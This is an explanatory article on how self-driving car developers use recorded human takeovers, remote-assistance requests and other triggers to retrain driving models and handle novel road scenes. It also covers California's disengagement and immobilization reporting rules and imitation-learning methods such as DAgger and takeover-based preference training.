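# The "wildcard" problem in self-driving: learning from human takeovers and meeting new situations

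## What a takeover is and why new situations are hard

An automated driving system steers, brakes and accelerates a car by itself, and every such system sometimes makes mistakes. In many of these cars, a human driver sits ready to step in. When that driver assumes control, engineers call it a takeover, and the car can record the moments around it. Developers train later versions of the system on these recordings because each one shows where the system failed, or where somebody thought it was about to. But sooner or later, a car will meet a situation unlike any its developers have on file. People informally call this the "wildcard" problem, though the term has no agreed definition. The nearest research term is a novel scene, meaning one with no close precedent in the system's data.

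### A street cleaner in the road

A production car in China was driving itself under human supervision when a sanitation worker came into its path. The system planned a path that left the worker too little room, so the driver took over and steered left. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes this case, one of more than 11,000 takeovers from city driving in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each time, the car stored data from 30 seconds before the takeover to 30 seconds after it. The data include what the cameras and other sensors picked up, the paths the system had planned, and what the driver did instead.

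The system could learn two things from that minute. The driver's path after the takeover is an example of better driving, and the seconds before it show, more crudely, that whatever the system was doing ended with a human stepping in. Neither lesson is fully reliable. The driver may have reacted late, in which case a model that copies the recording learns to swerve late. Or the driver may have been nervous and the system's plan perfectly good. Ren and colleagues built their training method around these two problems. A further gap is harder to close, since no recording shows whether the car would have missed the worker if the driver had not intervened.

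A takeover is one form of disengagement, the end of automated driving before the trip is over. The system can start a disengagement by signalling that it needs help, or a human can start it without being asked. Public counts may follow a narrower legal definition. California used to make companies report every deactivation during testing, including precautionary ones. In 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) replaced that count with one limited to takeovers that follow a malfunction or degradation of the system. The DMV explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it made the change because the old figures offered no meaningful insight into safety.

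### With and without a driver

The street cleaner's case needed someone in the driver's seat. In supervised operation, the system drives while a human watches both the road and the system. The testing rules in California DMV's *Order to Adopt* require a test driver to be able to take control at any time and to do so immediately.

A driverless car has no one in the driver's seat to take over, so it needs other arrangements. Under California's definition, a remote assistant gives the car information or advice but does not drive it. A remote driver brakes and steers in real time. The car can also bring itself to a stable stop, which the rules call a minimal risk condition. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, relies on remote advice at some traffic lights that have lost power. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally "request a confirmation check" before proceeding, according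 to a company statement in Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025).

The difference matters for learning as well as for safety, because a driver's takeover leaves a whole driven path that a model can copy, while a remote assistant's answer leaves only a yes, a no or a hint. In September 2026 a driverless Waymo drove around barricades and rolled slowly through a Denver farmers' market while vendors were setting up. It stopped when people came near, and nobody was hurt. The Daily Beast's *Vendors Stunned as Driverless Waymo Goes Rogue at Market* quotes the market's manager as saying, "It's sort of just like, we have to usher it out." The car had no driver, so any data it stored that morning did not include a demonstration from the driver's seat of how to do better.

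### What a driving model has and has not seen

The system's driving model, which turns sensor data into a planned path, chose the bad path around the street cleaner. Older designs split this work among separate programs that detect objects, predict their movements and plan a route between them. An end-to-end model does the whole task in one trained network. The model in the Chinese cars takes in seven camera views and laser distance measurements, proposes 32 possible paths for the next six seconds, and selects the one with the highest confidence score. It repeats this ten times a second, so the car drives only the first stretch of each plan.

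Most such models begin with imitation learning. Training software feeds the network the sensor data from one moment of recorded driving, compares the path the network plans with the path the human drove, and adjusts the network's internal numbers to shrink the gap. It repeats this for millions of other moments. The training distribution is the mix of situations in those recordings, each in proportion to how often it occurs.

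Training of this kind lowers the average error, which rare scenes barely affect. Suppose that one kind of scene makes up 0.03 per cent of the data and that the model's error there is a hundred times its error elsewhere. The average rises by only about 3 per cent. A model can therefore perform very well on average and still handle a street cleaner very badly. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed training datasets contain too few dangerous or unusual moments, and that takeovers are a comparatively cheap way to collect more of them.

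In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6.4 million miles of Waymo's driving logs for rare and difficult scenes. An automatic search kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1 per cent, and human reviewers then rejected some 70 per cent of those, leaving about 0.03 per cent of the original miles. The remaining scenes included cyclists losing control, furniture or animals on the road, and uniformed people directing traffic around building works. Engineers use the term "long tail" for the very many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common. The search relied heavily on criteria its designers had written beforehand, so the 0.03 per cent figure reflects how rare the anticipated kinds of strange situation are and gives little information about those nobody thought to look for.

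Whether a situation counts as rare also depends on the dataset. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces a collection of a thousand difficult scenes and defines rarity using nuScenes, an established driving dataset. The paper treats the most common kinds of scene, up to 80 per cent of the total, as normal and the rest as long tail. Night driving falls in the long tail because 88 per cent of the nuScenes scenes are by day. Darkness is an ordinary driving condition, but a model trained on nuScenes would see few examples of it and might therefore struggle with it.

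An edge case is a rare situation that the system handles badly or that its designers did not provide for. Ed Olson, who runs the self-driving company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew the example of a pedestrian carrying a disco ball. An edge case may have precedents, like the street cleaner, which is now in a training set. A novel scene is one without precedents. It stops being novel once a fleet has encountered it and kept the recording, so the same carnival procession can be novel to one company's cars and familiar to another's.

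### Correcting, recognising, coping

Developers may want three different things from the street cleaner's minute. They may want the car to correct the failure, so that it leaves enough room if the same thing happens again. They may want it to recognise a similar situation in time to slow down or warn someone. Or they may hope that it will cope better with a scene that has no precedent. The phrase "learns from its mistakes" often doesn't distinguish these goals, so a few invented variations on the street cleaner example will help show how they differ.

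If the retrained car gives the worker room when the developers replay the identical scene, they have corrected a known failure, but they do not yet know why the car passed. The model may have learned that people walking towards the lane need space, or it may have learned to respond to something much more local, such as an orange vest beside that particular kerb. Either would produce the same swerve in the replay.

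The next worker might wear a dark jacket and back out from behind a parked van on another street. The car has to treat this scene like the earlier one in the respect that matters, and do so early enough to act. Some evidence suggests that retraining can help in new scenes like this. Ren and colleagues tested their model in simulated scenes rebuilt from takeover recordings that they had kept out of its training. In one, a pedestrian enters the car's path. The original model braked at no more than about 2.5 metres per second squared and hit the pedestrian. The retrained model braked earlier and harder, at about 3.8, slowed almost to a standstill, and drove on once the way was clear. Because the recording was not used in training, the result shows more than memorization, but it is a single scene, chosen as an illustration, and a pedestrian in the road is among the more familiar cases in the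 long tail of rare situations.

A car can also recognise a hazard without acting on it. A separate warning program might flag the second worker while the driving model keeps planning the same bad path. The warning helps only if a driver or some fallback manoeuvre can use the extra seconds it provides.

Next, a shop mannequin has fallen off a lorry and lies across the lane. It has a human outline, so a system that looks for resemblances should raise an alarm, and the car should slow down. But waiting, which works for a street cleaner who will soon move on, doesn't work here, because the mannequin will block the lane until somebody drags it away. It would be worse, though, if a model learned from the mannequin to edge past motionless human shapes, because the next one could be a person who has collapsed.

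In the last example, a parade float fills the street at walking pace, with dancers in front and a crowd drifting across both pavements. If the fleet has never recorded a parade, it has no similar earlier failure to compare the scene with. A different kind of alarm, which reacts to inputs far from the training data (out-of-distribution detection), might still go off, but it wouldn't indicate what to do. The car would need facts about parades to decide whether to wait, reverse, obey a marshal's hand signals or turn into a side street.

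Stopping is the usual fallback, but this cautious response to a strange scene can be a poor one. On 14 December 2025, a driverless Waymo stopped at a narrow bridge in Venice, Los Angeles, while a Christmas boat parade passed underneath, and it stayed there for 45 minutes, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Paralyzed By Venice Canal Parade* (2025). Cars backed up behind it on the one-way street. An onlooker quoted by Wilkins, in *Waymo Paralyzed by Parade, Blocks Traffic for 45 Minutes*, blamed the number of pedestrians, though they "weren't directly in the way", but this is a bystander's guess about the software.

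A self-driving car that handles strange scenes well may still struggle with ordinary ones. Waymo's cars have had trouble around school buses, which Tech Brew pointed out are too common to count as edge cases.

### The first encounter

Professor Eckehard Steinbach's group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) worked with BMW to build a program that learns from recorded takeovers to warn a driver before the next one. It can recognise trouble only if the situations "were seen before", according to TUM's *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance* (2021). The trade publication Tech Briefs asked Steinbach what is still hard for self-driving cars, in an interview reprinted in MfgRobots' *TUM AI System Predicts Self‑Driving Car Failures Up to 7 Seconds Early*, and he named novel scenes. Such a scene makes a human intervene, the intervention turns the scene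 into training data, and the program can then help to flag it the next time. But Steinbach said it was still hard to spot "an entirely novel scene the first time it is encountered" and then handle it properly.

By this account, even the next time the car meets the same situation, the system only gives a warning, and the driver still has to do the driving. The first time, the system has two separate problems: noticing that the scene is new and knowing what to do in it. Learning this way also depends on someone handling that first encounter. In a supervised car the driver does, but a driverless car has nobody in the seat to take over, so its passengers and the people around it bear the risk.

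Driving models have changed a great deal since Steinbach spoke, but they still have trouble with new situations. Ren and colleagues, writing in November 2026, had thousands of takeovers to learn from but still left "extremely rare corner cases" to future work.

One way to prepare for new situations is to stage them before they occur on the road. In 2015 the Google project that became Waymo had a team that invented "rare and diabolical situations" and staged them on a test track. Waymo's *How do we prepare for rare and odd situations on the road?* (2015) describes people emerging from a portable toilet at the roadside, sometimes slowly and sometimes at a leap, while the car approached at different speeds and distances. Simulation then turned a single scene into hundreds or thousands of variants. This helps because each staged situation has been tried before any member of the public encounters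 it. But the team can stage only what it can imagine, and the company acknowledged that even a million miles of testing would not show everything.

Olson thinks collecting cases is the wrong approach altogether, and likens it to Pokémon. In Olson's view, there are so many rare situations that cars will keep meeting new ones however many their makers have collected. A car instead needs to be able to reason through unfamiliar situations, as a sixteen-year-old fresh from driving lessons can after seeing very little on the road.

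The point about collecting is hard to dispute, but the comparison slightly overstates the advantage of reasoning, which also draws on precedents, though not from driving. A sixteen-year-old has watched parades, handled dolls and seen people fall over, and only the driving is new. Similarly, a parade float may be missing from every takeover recording a company owns but still be familiar from photographs, films and text. That is part of the appeal of building driving models on large language models that also process images. Xu and colleagues see promise in this approach because of the general knowledge such models bring.

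## How takeovers are recorded and what the records leave out

Developers most want to see the seconds before a takeover, but nobody knows in advance when one will happen, so the car has to record all the time. Its computer keeps the latest sensor data in a buffer, a temporary store in which new data overwrites the oldest. When a trigger event occurs, the computer saves the buffer's contents and keeps recording for a while. In the Chinese cars that Ren and colleagues studied, the trigger is the takeover itself, which falls in the middle of a sixty-second record.

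Crash recorders work the same way. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* requires test cars to store at least the last 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision. The choice of trigger limits what developers can learn later, because the buffer soon loses data from events that did not set off a trigger.

### From the car to the training set

Saved records then have to reach the developer, and they are large. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that the company has exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). A large fleet can hardly upload all of its sensor data, so triggers also help limit what the cars send.

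Ren and colleagues then discarded records with missing sensor data or breaks in the recorded path. This left 11,162 segments, or about 186 hours of driving, containing just over four million usable frames (a frame is the data from one instant). Some of the cars carry one laser scanner and others two, so the researchers also converted the data to a common format. Such cleaning is routine, but it may bias the data. If sensors drop out more often in heavy rain than in dry weather, for example, the filter removes some of the unusual scenes along with the faulty files. Ren and colleagues do not report how many records they discarded.

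Developers also sort takeovers by type. In the raw Chinese records, 35.8 per cent concerned navigation, 33.5 per cent lane changes and 22.3 per cent obstacle avoidance. Braking, traffic signals and everything else made up the remaining 8.4 per cent. On these figures, the typical takeover is fairly ordinary. Ren and colleagues' navigation example is a car that failed to follow its route into a right turn. The street cleaner belongs to the smaller obstacle group. A fleet that collects takeovers to find strange scenes will have to search through many missed turns and awkward lane changes.

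These categories describe what the car was doing but not why it failed. A car may miss a right turn because its map is out of date, because it began to change lanes too late, or because a lorry was in the way. More examples of good driving might fix the late lane change but would not fix the map. Ren and colleagues cite an earlier system, DRARL, that identifies the likely reason for a disengagement and then generates similar scenes for training.

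Some disengagements contain no lesson about driving. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car in California hit a road divider and a traffic sign. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for legislators, quotes an account of the federal investigation. Investigators found that a diagnostic program could misread a harmless rounding difference as an error in the car's position. The automated system shut itself down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. The company corrected the code; more training on that stretch of road would not have fixed the fault.

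The last step is to choose which data to train on and how to treat it. Ren and colleagues kept the whole minute, but treated the last six seconds before the takeover as suspect and the earlier automated driving and the human driving after the takeover as acceptable. They also set some takeover records aside and rebuilt 596 of them as test scenes. Other vehicles cutting in account for 41.1 per cent of these scenes and junctions for 32.2 per cent. Navigation, the largest group among the takeovers, has no category of its own in the test scenes. A developer more interested in wildcards could select the rarest takeovers instead, but would first have to decide what counts as rare.

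### When the driver gets it wrong

In training, a takeover serves as a label for the driving before and after it, and that label comes from one person who had only a moment to react.

In the street cleaner's case, Ren and colleagues tried moving the driver's swerve earlier, and their scoring program rated the earlier version better than the recorded one. Lateness matters because plain imitation learning compares the model's six-second plan with the next six seconds of recorded driving. If the plan starts two seconds before a takeover, the first two seconds of the recording show the system making its mistake, and the last four show the driver correcting it. A model that copies all six seconds learns to make the mistake first.

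Developers can't assume that every driver is, say, a second late. In another of the Chinese records, the driver took over on a sharply curved ramp because the car was in danger of hitting the kerb. When Ren and colleagues moved that correction earlier, some of the resulting paths left the drivable area, because a swerve that fits one point on a bend doesn't fit a point twenty metres before it.

A needless takeover is harder to spot afterwards, because the driver's path usually looks sensible. For example, a car may be waiting behind a delivery van for the oncoming lane to clear when the driver loses patience, takes the wheel and squeezes past. The record shows a human apparently correcting a machine, and a model that copies it learns to squeeze past vans. A driver may also take over to stop for petrol, which in the data could look much like the system missing a turn. Ren and colleagues give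 no rate for late or needless takeovers, so their paper doesn't show how many of the 11,162 labels are wrong.

Drivers can also fail to take over when they should, and this may leave no trace. If the car passes within inches of a cyclist while the driver is looking away and therefore doesn't take over, a fleet that saves only takeovers has no record of the close pass. Even within a saved minute, the six-second rule can class a failure as normal driving, as it would if the close pass came ten seconds before the driver took over for another reason.

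Even a well-timed takeover prevents anyone from seeing what the car would have done. In one of the Chinese records, the driver took over during a right turn at night with a vehicle coming the other way. Ren and colleagues describe the danger as a potential collision. The car stored the path it was planning at that moment, but the system would have replaced that plan about sixty times over the next six seconds, and one of the later plans might have included braking. The oncoming driver might also have braked. Ren and colleagues therefore avoid labelling the system's unexecuted plans as good or bad. Developers can rebuild the scene in simulation and let the system carry on, but the result depends on how realistically the simulated traffic behaves.

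A record contains only what the sensors picked up. If the driver takes over because of a child whom the cameras missed, the recording shows a swerve on an apparently empty road, for no visible reason. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of AI foundations, makes a related argument for combining cameras with radar and lidar (laser distance measurement): "if you just can't see it, the AI can't do much."

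### Signals from a car with no driver

A driverless car has no driver to take over, so its developers need other triggers for recording difficult scenes. The nearest equivalent is a request for remote assistance, made when the car meets "a situation it cannot manage", in the words of the California State Assembly paper. The remote assistant can reply with advice or with a revised goal or task. Each request shows when and where the system could not decide what to do, and the reply adds a human judgement. For collecting novel scenes, a request is better than a takeover in one respect, because a nervous driver cannot cause it.

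A system's requests for help capture the situations it found difficult but miss those it wrongly treated as easy, because a system that is confident in a bad plan never asks. The human assistant who answers can also be mistaken. A hasty "yes, proceed" is recorded as approval, and the developers may notice the error only if something goes wrong afterwards.

Hard braking is another common trigger because a car can measure it without interpreting the scene. California's new reporting rules define it as a deceleration of more than 5 metres per second squared that lasts at least half a second and reduces the car's speed by at least 3 metres per second. A rule like this catches late reactions, but it can miss a car that hardly reacts. In the simulated pedestrian case, for example, the original model never braked hard enough to reach the threshold. The collision would have revealed the failure,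 but if the pedestrian had jumped clear, a trigger with that threshold would have recorded nothing.

Developers can look for near misses directly. Software can calculate, for instance, how soon two road users would have collided if neither had changed course, and save every case below some limit. This would catch the cyclist whom the inattentive driver never saw. The limit is hard to set, because people walking through a car park pass within a metre of slow cars all day without danger.

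Waymo uses a broader method. It has built a separate AI program, called the Critic, that searches the millions of miles its cars drive each week and tens of billions of simulated miles for unsafe or illegal behaviour, uncomfortable braking and clumsy turns. Riders and local communities also send in complaints and comments. Other programs label the cases from both sources, and engineers then retrain the driving models and test the new versions in simulation before a safety review.

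Reviewing ordinary driving in this way makes developers less dependent on any single trigger. But the Critic needs some standard of bad driving, and that standard may not apply in a very strange scene. A program tuned to flag a car for crossing a solid line would presumably flag it even when a police officer waves the car across. Waymo built the Critic separate from its driving system so that the system would not end up "grading its own homework". The separation helps less if both programs have learned from the same fleet's data and have the same gaps.

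Shadow comparison requires no takeover. The driving model runs in the background while a person drives, and it produces plans that the car never carries out. Software compares each plan with what the person did and saves the moments when they differ most. Because the person isn't reacting to the machine, these records avoid the problem of late and needless interventions. The method also works in cars whose owners never switch on automated driving, so it is a cheap way to search a lot of ordinary traffic for scenes that the model interprets wrongly.

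Harmless differences between the system's choice and the driver's are very common. Ren and colleagues tested their scoring program on 15,202 frames of expert driving that included no takeovers. From 133 candidate paths, it chose ones that ended, on average, 4.3 metres from where the human driver was six seconds later. Most of that gap probably comes from speed, since a car that drives slightly faster for six seconds ends up several metres further along without doing anything wrong. A shadow system that raised an alarm at every four-metre difference would flag a lot of good driving. A higher limit would reduce false alarms but also miss the small sideways differences that determine whether a car clears a street cleaner.

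Shadow comparison also can't show what would have happened if the model had been driving. The human's driving determines what the car sees next, so the model is never tested on the situations its own plans would lead to. If each of its plans drifts slightly to the left, the next one, a tenth of a second later, still starts from the middle of the lane because a person is steering.

### Supervised miles and driverless miles

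Companies disagree about which of these kinds of experience is worth more. The two sides work at different levels of automation, as defined by the engineering body SAE International. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but the human must supervise throughout. At Level 4, it needs no human as long as it stays within the conditions its makers specified.

Tesla's approach starts from Level 2. Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* describes how the company trains its Full Self-Driving system on data from customers' cars, whose drivers remain legally responsible. *In 2 Years and 8 Months, Waymo Outgrew Uber*, from the trade newsletter Road to Autonomy, counts 1.48 million subscriptions worldwide in the second quarter of 2026. If each subscriber's car drove ten miles a day under the system's control, the fleet would cover about 200 million miles in two weeks. Waymo's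 lessons are named for roughly that distance, which took the company years to drive.

Waymo argues in its August 2026 post that miles of this kind lead to a "false summit". The company believes that a driver-assistance system, however good, matures only when it is solely responsible for the driving. It says driverless operation brings out new situations "that humans or simulations might unconsciously smooth over". The post doesn't name Tesla, but Electrek and Axios both read it as aimed at Tesla.

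A supervising driver who sees a confusing junction ahead may take over well before the system gets into difficulty, so the developers learn nothing about that difficulty. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, by the California State Assembly paper's count, and dispatchers had to telephone the company 31 times to get vehicles moved. If every car had had a supervising driver, those drivers would probably have steered through the dark junctions themselves. The fleet would then have recorded many easy takeovers, with little sign that driverless cars might block the streets.

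Still, Waymo sells driverless rides, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Its post gives no example or count of situations that only driverless miles revealed. The industry also needed supervised miles to reach driverless operation. California's 2026 rules require companies to test passenger cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver before they begin driverless testing (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

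The supervised fleet is probably better at finding strange scenes, because it visits far more roads and a human can often show the system what to do when something odd happens. That advantage depends on drivers paying attention and on triggers that save the right minutes of driving. Waymo's argument is hard to answer on what happens after the system gets into trouble, because a supervised record usually switches to human driving at that point. According to Electrek, Tesla had driven 380,000 miles without supervision by July 2026, about what Waymo drives in a day. Tesla has to draw any lessons that require an empty driver's seat from those miles, which are far fewer than its supervised miles.

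### California's disengagement reports

Outsiders see almost none of these recordings. For more than a decade, the closest public substitute was a set of annual reports to California's DMV, which journalists and companies were tempted to treat as a ranking of developers.

Under the legal definition in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a company had to report a deactivation if the technology had failed, or if safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. For a driverless car, it had to report a deactivation if the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it. This rule was narrower than the California DMV's later description of it, which covered any deactivation, even a routine or precautionary one. A company did not have to report that a test driver had switched the system off at the end of a shift,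 and whether it had to report a takeover made out of caution depended on how it understood "requires".

Each report listed the type of road, what caused the disengagement, and whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had started it. It also listed the miles each car had driven in autonomous mode each month. The last full set of reports covers December 2024 to November 2025. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) puts the total for that period at more than 9 million miles. The Assembly's paper adds that 4.192 million of those miles were driverless, so for nearly half of the miles there was nobody in the driver's seat to take over.

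The reports left out much more driving. Companies did not have to include simulation, private roads or testing in other states. Systems below SAE Level 3 were exempt, which excluded customers' takeovers from Level 2 systems such as Tesla's. Companies also did not have to report driving under a deployment permit. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* defines deployment as operation on public roads outside a testing programme. This exemption excluded the most mature self-driving operations in the state. The California State Assembly paper puts Waymo's mileage in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025 at 61.5 million, including 32.3 million with passengers. The disengagement counts do not cover whatever share of those miles Waymo drove under its deployment permit.

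The figures made it easy to calculate miles driven per disengagement and rank companies by the result, but such a ranking can mislead. For example, one company might test for 100,000 miles in the centre of San Francisco, tell its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and report 100 disengagements. Another might test for the same distance on quiet suburban roads, tell its drivers to wait until they have no choice, and report ten. The second company would look ten times better but could well have the worse system. Publishing the ratio also rewards companies for asking drivers to wait longer before taking over, which is a bad incentive on public roads. The California DMV warned that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

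Comparing one company's reports from year to year is a little more informative, but only if the company keeps testing in the same places under the same instructions. A company that is making progress usually moves to harder streets.

### What companies report now

The California DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that abolish disengagement reports. Companies had lobbied for this, arguing that drivers often disengage for reasons unrelated to a failure, and the DMV accepted this argument. Parts of the rules took effect at once. The new monthly testing reports became compulsory 120 days after the rules' effective date, which would be 26 August 2026 if the rules took effect when adopted.

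For supervised testing, companies now report only takeovers that follow a system failure (a malfunction or degradation). Each report gives the date, time and location, and explains the cause in plain language. To close one gap in the records, companies must include every such failure, even if their own simulation predicts that nothing would have happened without the takeover.

It is unclear whether the street cleaner would count. Every part of that system may have been working as designed when it planned a bad path, and on a strict reading the company would not need to report this. The permitted categories of cause include construction and the actions of other road users, which suggests a wider reading. If companies choose the strict reading, the new figures will reflect broken sensors and crashed software more than unfamiliar scenes, and the old reports, despite their faults, will have been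 the better guide to wildcards.

The main new measure for driverless cars is the immobilization. The Assembly's paper describes this as a stop in a live traffic lane from which the car cannot continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely. Each report records how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on railway tracks, and what the company tried first, including remote assistance. The DMV will therefore learn of cases where remote advice failed, but stops that a remote assistant resolved with brief advice seem to fall outside the definition.

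Long stops can also fall outside the definition of immobilization. The California State Assembly paper gives the San Francisco power cut as an example of immobilization, but adds that the Waymo cars eventually completed their trips. Read literally, the definition excludes a car that blocks a junction for ten minutes and then drives off by itself. A car that stops because a protester has put a traffic cone on its bonnet, as activists did in 2023, does count if somebody has to come and move it.

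Companies must also report hard braking in autonomous mode, using the threshold described above, but only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. The Assembly's paper links hard braking to cars hitting self-driving ones from behind, and cites an analysis in which rear-end collisions made up 58 per cent of crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022. The California DMV had proposed that companies applying for a driverless permit explain what caused each braking event and what they had done about it. It dropped the idea because this would have been laborious.

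Reports now cover some of the commercial driving that the old system left out. According to the Assembly's paper, both deployed and test fleets must report system failures, immobilizations and mileage, but only test fleets must report hard braking. Since 1 July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, and the company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it.

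None of these reports routinely includes the sensor data, though the DMV can ask for up to 30 seconds of it after a system failure. The braking form has a field for the kind of object the system perceived when it braked, and one of the permitted answers is "no recognized object". That answer could describe a car that braked for nothing or one that rightly braked for something its software had no category for, and the form doesn't distinguish between them.

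## Training a driving model on human corrections

Developers have far more recordings of good driving than of takeovers, but good drivers rarely get into positions from which a car needs rescuing. Suppose a model trained by plain imitation drifts a few centimetres to the left in its lane. The view from there is slightly unusual compared with its training data, so its next plan is slightly less reliable, and the car drifts further. A few seconds later it is straddling the lane line, where the recorded drivers almost never were, and the model has hardly any examples of how to get back. Engineers call this compounding error. A takeover record is useful partly because it begins in such a position, one that the model's own driving led to.

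### How fast errors compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put numbers on the problem. They divide a trip into T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the chance that the model chooses differently from a human expert at any one step, measured in the situations that the expert's own driving produces. Write J for the expected total cost of a trip. Plain imitation then guarantees only that

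J(model) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The square arises because the model has T chances to make its first mistake, each with a probability of about ε, and after that mistake it may fail at every remaining step, up to T of them. For a model that replans ten times a second, a one-minute drive has 600 steps. If it errs at one step in 10,000, its mistakes can add the equivalent of 36 failed steps. On a two-minute drive they can add 144, four times as many. These are worst cases, which some constructed problems reach. Mistakes usually compound less in lane driving, because human drivers also wander a little and their recordings include small recoveries.

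The extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the trip if the model rarely errs in the situations that its own driving produces. In that case

J(model) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

where ε is now the error rate in those situations, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert does all the driving afterwards. With u = 5 and the same error rate, the one-minute drive loses at most 0.3 steps and the two-minute drive 0.6.

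The size of the improvement depends on u. If an expert can undo any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the improvement is large. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the trip, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before. Road driving involves both kinds of mistake. A driver can correct a drift within a lane in a second or two, but cannot undo pulling out in front of a lorry. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in their training method, R²LPL, which keeps only the failures from which the car could still have recovered and looks up a feasible correction for each.

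### Letting the learner drive

Ross and colleagues proposed a procedure called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to get a low error rate in the situations that the model's own driving leads to. An expert drives first, and the developers train a model on the recording. Then the model drives, and the expert gives the right action for every situation it gets into. The developers add these labelled situations to all the earlier data, train a new model on the whole collection, and let it drive. After several rounds, they keep the model that does best on a separate check. In the early rounds, when the model is still poor, the expert's action can replace the model's at randomly chosen steps to keep the car from constantly going off the road.

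Ross and colleagues tried this in a kart-racing video game whose track floats in space, so a kart that strays too far falls off. With plain imitation, extra laps of human driving did not help, because the laps were all much alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of about one lap each, and never after fifteen. In Super Mario Bros., the program trained by plain imitation often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from some distance away and the data had no examples of what to do right next to one.

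Besides a small u, DAgger's guarantee requires that some single model can do well on all the collected situations together. The proof also requires a strongly convex training loss (roughly, one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point), which deep networks generally don't have. Even when these conditions hold, the number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to u times T, given unlimited data in each round. ε is an average over the situations the model tends to meet, so a parade float that turns up once in a million trips hardly affects it.

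DAgger also requires a human expert to keep steering while the model drives, even though the car doesn't respond, or responds only when the procedure hands over control. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that people steer badly under these conditions because they rely on feeling the car react. When it seems to lag, they overcorrect, which makes the labels worse.

In the human-gated version, the model drives until the human judges that it has entered a dangerous situation. The human then takes over completely, brings the car back to safety and returns control to the model. The developers add only these recoveries to the training set, then retrain the model on everything collected so far. Supervised driving on the road is very similar, except that a fleet's drivers are ordinary customers or safety testers and the retraining may come months later.

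Kelly and colleagues tested all three methods on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars on a two-lane road. In roughly a kilometre of driving each, the model trained by plain imitation collided once and left the road six times, the DAgger model collided once and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger model did neither. That is very little driving, and they treat the result only as a reason for further testing. They also note that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where a human can't spot danger and react quickly.

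Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to set a threshold for danger. They built the model as an ensemble, a group of networks trained for the same task, and measured how much the networks disagreed whenever the human took over. The threshold was the average of the later values. In simulation, the trained model collided about 12 times as often per metre when it started in situations above the threshold as when it started below it.

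### From copying to preferring

A takeover provides both an example of what to do and a comparison, since the human's action was presumably better than what the model was doing. Plain imitation and both forms of DAgger use only the example, while preference learning uses the comparison.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) combined the two in *TakeAD*. They knew of no public collection of takeovers, so they made their own in CARLA, a driving simulator. A rule-based program called PDM-Lite, which reads the exact position of every road user from the simulator, stood in for the human. It ran in the background while the model drove, and took over for two seconds if it predicted a collision or if its steering differed from the model's by more than a set amount. They focused on the kinds of scene where the model scored poorly, and discarded the few recordings in which PDM-Lite itself crashed, got stuck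 or left the route. The first round produced 8,596 samples, and the next four produced about 6,000 each.

An expert program of this sort is not subject to distraction or impatience, so its data lack the usual defects of human takeover labels. But the data may have another defect, because the program can brake for a pedestrian who is still hidden from the cameras, and a model that receives only camera images cannot learn the reason for the braking.

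Each round of training has an imitation stage and a preference stage. For imitation, the developers merge all the takeovers so far with the original demonstrations, and the model learns to copy them, as in DAgger. The preference stage uses only the latest takeovers. The model chooses its path from a fixed menu of 4,096, and its pedal and steering commands from a smaller menu. Let π(w) be the probability that it gives to the expert's choice and π(l) the probability of its own current favourite. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

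loss = −log σ(β log π(w) − β log π(l) − γ) + log σ(−γ)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β and γ are constants, both set to 0.1. If the model gives its most probable choice a probability of 0.6 and the expert's choice 0.1, the loss is about 0.098. The loss falls as the two probabilities approach each other. It reaches zero once the expert's choice is the model's most probable one, so the model stops changing in those cases.

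Liu and colleagues tested the trained model on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 difficult simulated routes, separate from those that supplied the takeovers. Before this extra training, the model completed 25.35 per cent of the routes on time and without a violation. One round of training raised this to 29.82 per cent with the imitation stage alone, 33.18 per cent with the preference stage alone, and 34.88 per cent with both. Liu and colleagues say imitation is weaker because it makes the good action more likely without suppressing the bad one. After four rounds the figure was 40.83 per cent. More rounds brought no further gain, which they attribute to the underlying model. It detects traffic lights as objects but doesn't recognise whether they are red or green, and takeovers can't teach it to respond to the colour because it has no input for that information.

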